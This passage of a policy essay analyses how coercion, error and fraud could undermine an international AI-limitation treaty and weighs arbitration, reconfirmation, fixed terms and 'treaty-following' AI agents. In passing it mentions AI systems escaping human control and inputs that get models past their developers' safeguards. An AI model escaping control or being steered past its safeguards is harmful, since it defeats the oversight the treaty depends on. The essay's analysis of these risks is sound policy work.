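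Including a warranty doesn't mean ministers will believe it, either. Scher and colleagues predict that China and the United States will each assume the other is hiding chips. If A's cabinet papers are full of such suspicions, a sentence in the treaty saying that A relied on B's figures won't persuade a tribunal.

To prepare for claims of error, the parties could state their assumptions about AI. They might write that they accept the cap on the basis that no existing method can train a system below it that can break into power grids. If someone later discovered that such a method had existed at signing, C could cite that sentence as proof that the assumption was an essential basis of its consent. The sentence would also help if C later argued that circumstances had changed. It would not support a plea of error based on a forecast, such as which methods will exist in three years.

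Negotiators who want a stable treaty would instead write down their doubts. Scher and colleagues admit that they chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training produces a particularly dangerous system. A treaty that included this admission would put every party on notice and defeat most pleas of error about the cap, but it would also leave C without a remedy if the cap turned out to be useless. A compromise treaty could list its assumptions and require the parties to meet within, say, 30 days if an assumption fails. That would give C a chance to change the terms without giving an automatic exit to a state looking for an excuse to leave.

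### A tribunal with real powers

Compulsory arbitration would help with every ground for challenging a treaty, because under the Vienna Convention disputes over coercion, error and fraud lead only to a recommendation. Each party would agree in advance that an independent tribunal could decide whether its consent, or another party's, was valid. The treaty could set a deadline of perhaps six months and let the tribunal make interim orders. While the case continued, the tribunal might order C to stay below the cap and A not to demand that C destroy more chips.

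If A coerced C, C's consent to the arbitration clause is void along with the rest of the treaty. This is a logical problem, but it should not matter much in practice. C can consent again when it brings the case, and A would look foolish if it claimed that the treaty was valid but the arbitration clause was not.

The main obstacle is that A and B would have to accept a tribunal they don't control, and it would ask to see intelligence files and unreleased models. They might accept one if each worried enough about the other cheating, but C would have little power to make them.

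### Benefits, endorsement and a second signature

If A and B offer C something valuable, C will have a weaker case if it later claims it was forced to join. Rasmussen thinks that mutually beneficial terms, or terms from an impartial process with outside security guarantees, are more plausibly a state's free choice. C is also less likely to want to leave. A and B could pay C for the chips it has to destroy. The risk is that other holdouts would wait for a better offer. Benefits also don't cancel a threat. If A's ambassador promises cheap AI services and also mentions missiles, C can still say it signed because of the missiles.

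Endorsement by the Security Council might help defend an agreement against a claim of coercion, although lawyers dispute its legal effect. It would not defeat a claim of fraud or error, since a resolution cannot make a false declaration true. In Ukraine's case, Rasmussen sees a practical advantage in the Council's involvement because it brings more states into the negotiations, some of which may support the weaker side and help guarantee the result. C could expect less from this if A and B were permanent members, because they would be writing the resolution that approved their own conduct.

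Having states reconfirm the agreement later is a better answer to coercion. The International Law Commission reasoned that a state that wanted to keep a coerced treaty after the threat had gone would in effect be concluding a new treaty, on an equal legal footing with the other side. An AI agreement could build this in by asking every state that joined under pressure to decide again after two years. A and B would first have to withdraw any forces, lift any sanctions meant to make C join, and promise not to punish a refusal. C would have to sign again, because silence might only mean that it was still afraid.

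Under Article 45, this would also rule out later claims of error and fraud based on facts that C already knew. C's losses during the first two years would need a separate settlement, because the new consent would not make the old one valid. A and B may find the risk that C might refuse unacceptable, but if they are sure it would refuse, they already have good reason to think it first signed because of the pressure.

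### Why a waiver would not work

A simpler clause, in which every party gives up the right to plead coercion, would fail for the same reason as the rest of the treaty. If a threat of bombing made C sign the treaty, it also made C accept the waiver, and Article 44 does not allow a tribunal to uphold one clause of a coerced treaty. A statement that C "joins freely" would have the same weakness, though A could offer it as evidence.

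Putting the waiver in a separate document would not help while the threat lasted, because Article 45 does not cover coercion. The International Law Commission left coercion out because the victim might not be able to use its rights freely. It also regarded the ban on force as a concern of every state, so C cannot waive it by agreement with A.

Waivers of error and fraud would be only slightly more effective. C can accept a risk that the treaty describes, such as the risk that the cap is too high. But C probably could not give up claims about facts it doesn't know, since Article 45 applies only once a state knows the facts. If A lied to obtain the waiver, C could challenge the waiver as well.

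### Five years, then a decision

Finke proposes a five-year agreement to limit AI, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits. Those conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or let it end. The model is the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, whose parties committed to research before they were ready to agree on specific measures. Finke would impose the limits from the start and postpone only the conditions for lifting them.

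A fixed term mainly reduces the need to plead changed circumstances. The International Law Commission thought that this plea would seldom or never matter for treaties of limited duration. It saw the plea as a lawful way out for states that might otherwise break the law to escape an outdated treaty, and an expiry date largely serves the same purpose. A fixed term also makes the other grounds less attractive. If C challenged its accession after two years and conciliation took 31 months, C would get a recommendation when the agreement had at most five months left. C would do nearly as well by waiting for the agreement to expire, except that expiry would not compensate it for its chips.

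Five years is also long enough for the original terms to become badly outdated. The middle rate of algorithmic improvement assumed earlier, threefold a year, is the historical trend that Scher and colleagues cite when they defend their ban on research. If that trend continued despite the ban, developers could, without needing approval, match the best model originally allowed before the five years were up.

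Finke acknowledges the main drawbacks of an expiry date. Companies that expect the limits to end can prepare for a burst of training, and everyone with a stake in the result knows when to lobby. A party could also threaten to let the agreement lapse unless it gets better terms. Scher and colleagues think five years may be too short, since nobody knows how long it will take to learn to control superintelligent systems. They want an agreement that could last for decades.

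A possible compromise between the two proposals is for the agreement to continue by default, but with each state having to renew its own consent every five years. That would give C its second signature. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the move to the next phase if unanimity were too difficult. If that group were just A and B, they could approve the move without C's consent, which would leave C in its original position.

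### What should a treaty-following AI do?

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes a very different way to make promises reliable. States increasingly expect to use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, in areas such as logistics, intelligence and military planning. Under the proposal, these agents would generally obey their government but refuse any action that would breach a designated treaty. A could then trust B's agents without watching everything they did. The agents might also help C, because the article suggests that the design could make it easier to keep enforcing promises to share AI's benefits.

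The agents would follow a text that the states had agreed on and certified. If C's accession is void but the text is still loaded into C's systems, C's own machines will go on enforcing the treaty. Some jurists once doubted that a ban on coerced treaties could work, because the threat that made a state sign would also make it comply. With treaty-following agents, A might not even need to keep up the threat to make C comply.

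The article's introduction lists the design of such treaties, state responsibility for the agents and the interpretation of the text among its main legal questions, but does not mention disputed validity. Its suggestions on interpretation are still relevant, namely that agents could apply the Vienna Convention's general rules or that states could set up special arbitral bodies for the treaty.

An agent should probably not decide for itself whether C was forced to consent. It would have to rely on documents from its government, which could forge them if it wanted to escape the treaty. Scher and colleagues note that people can still quite easily craft inputs that get AI models to do what their developers tried to prevent. But an agent also cannot stop following the treaty whenever its government says the treaty is void, because then the agent would add nothing to the government's own promise.

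A better rule would begin when a state sends formal notice of its challenge. Until a tribunal ruled, agents on both sides would take only actions that were lawful whether or not the treaty was valid, and would avoid irreversible steps. C's agents would keep training runs below the cap but would not help destroy chips or hand over new secrets. A's agents would refuse to help with an attack on C if its legality depended on C's consent to the treaty. C would still lose time if its claim was good, so the rule would need a fast tribunal. It would also need governments to leave the agents switched on, since a human officer could still carry out an order that an agent had refused.
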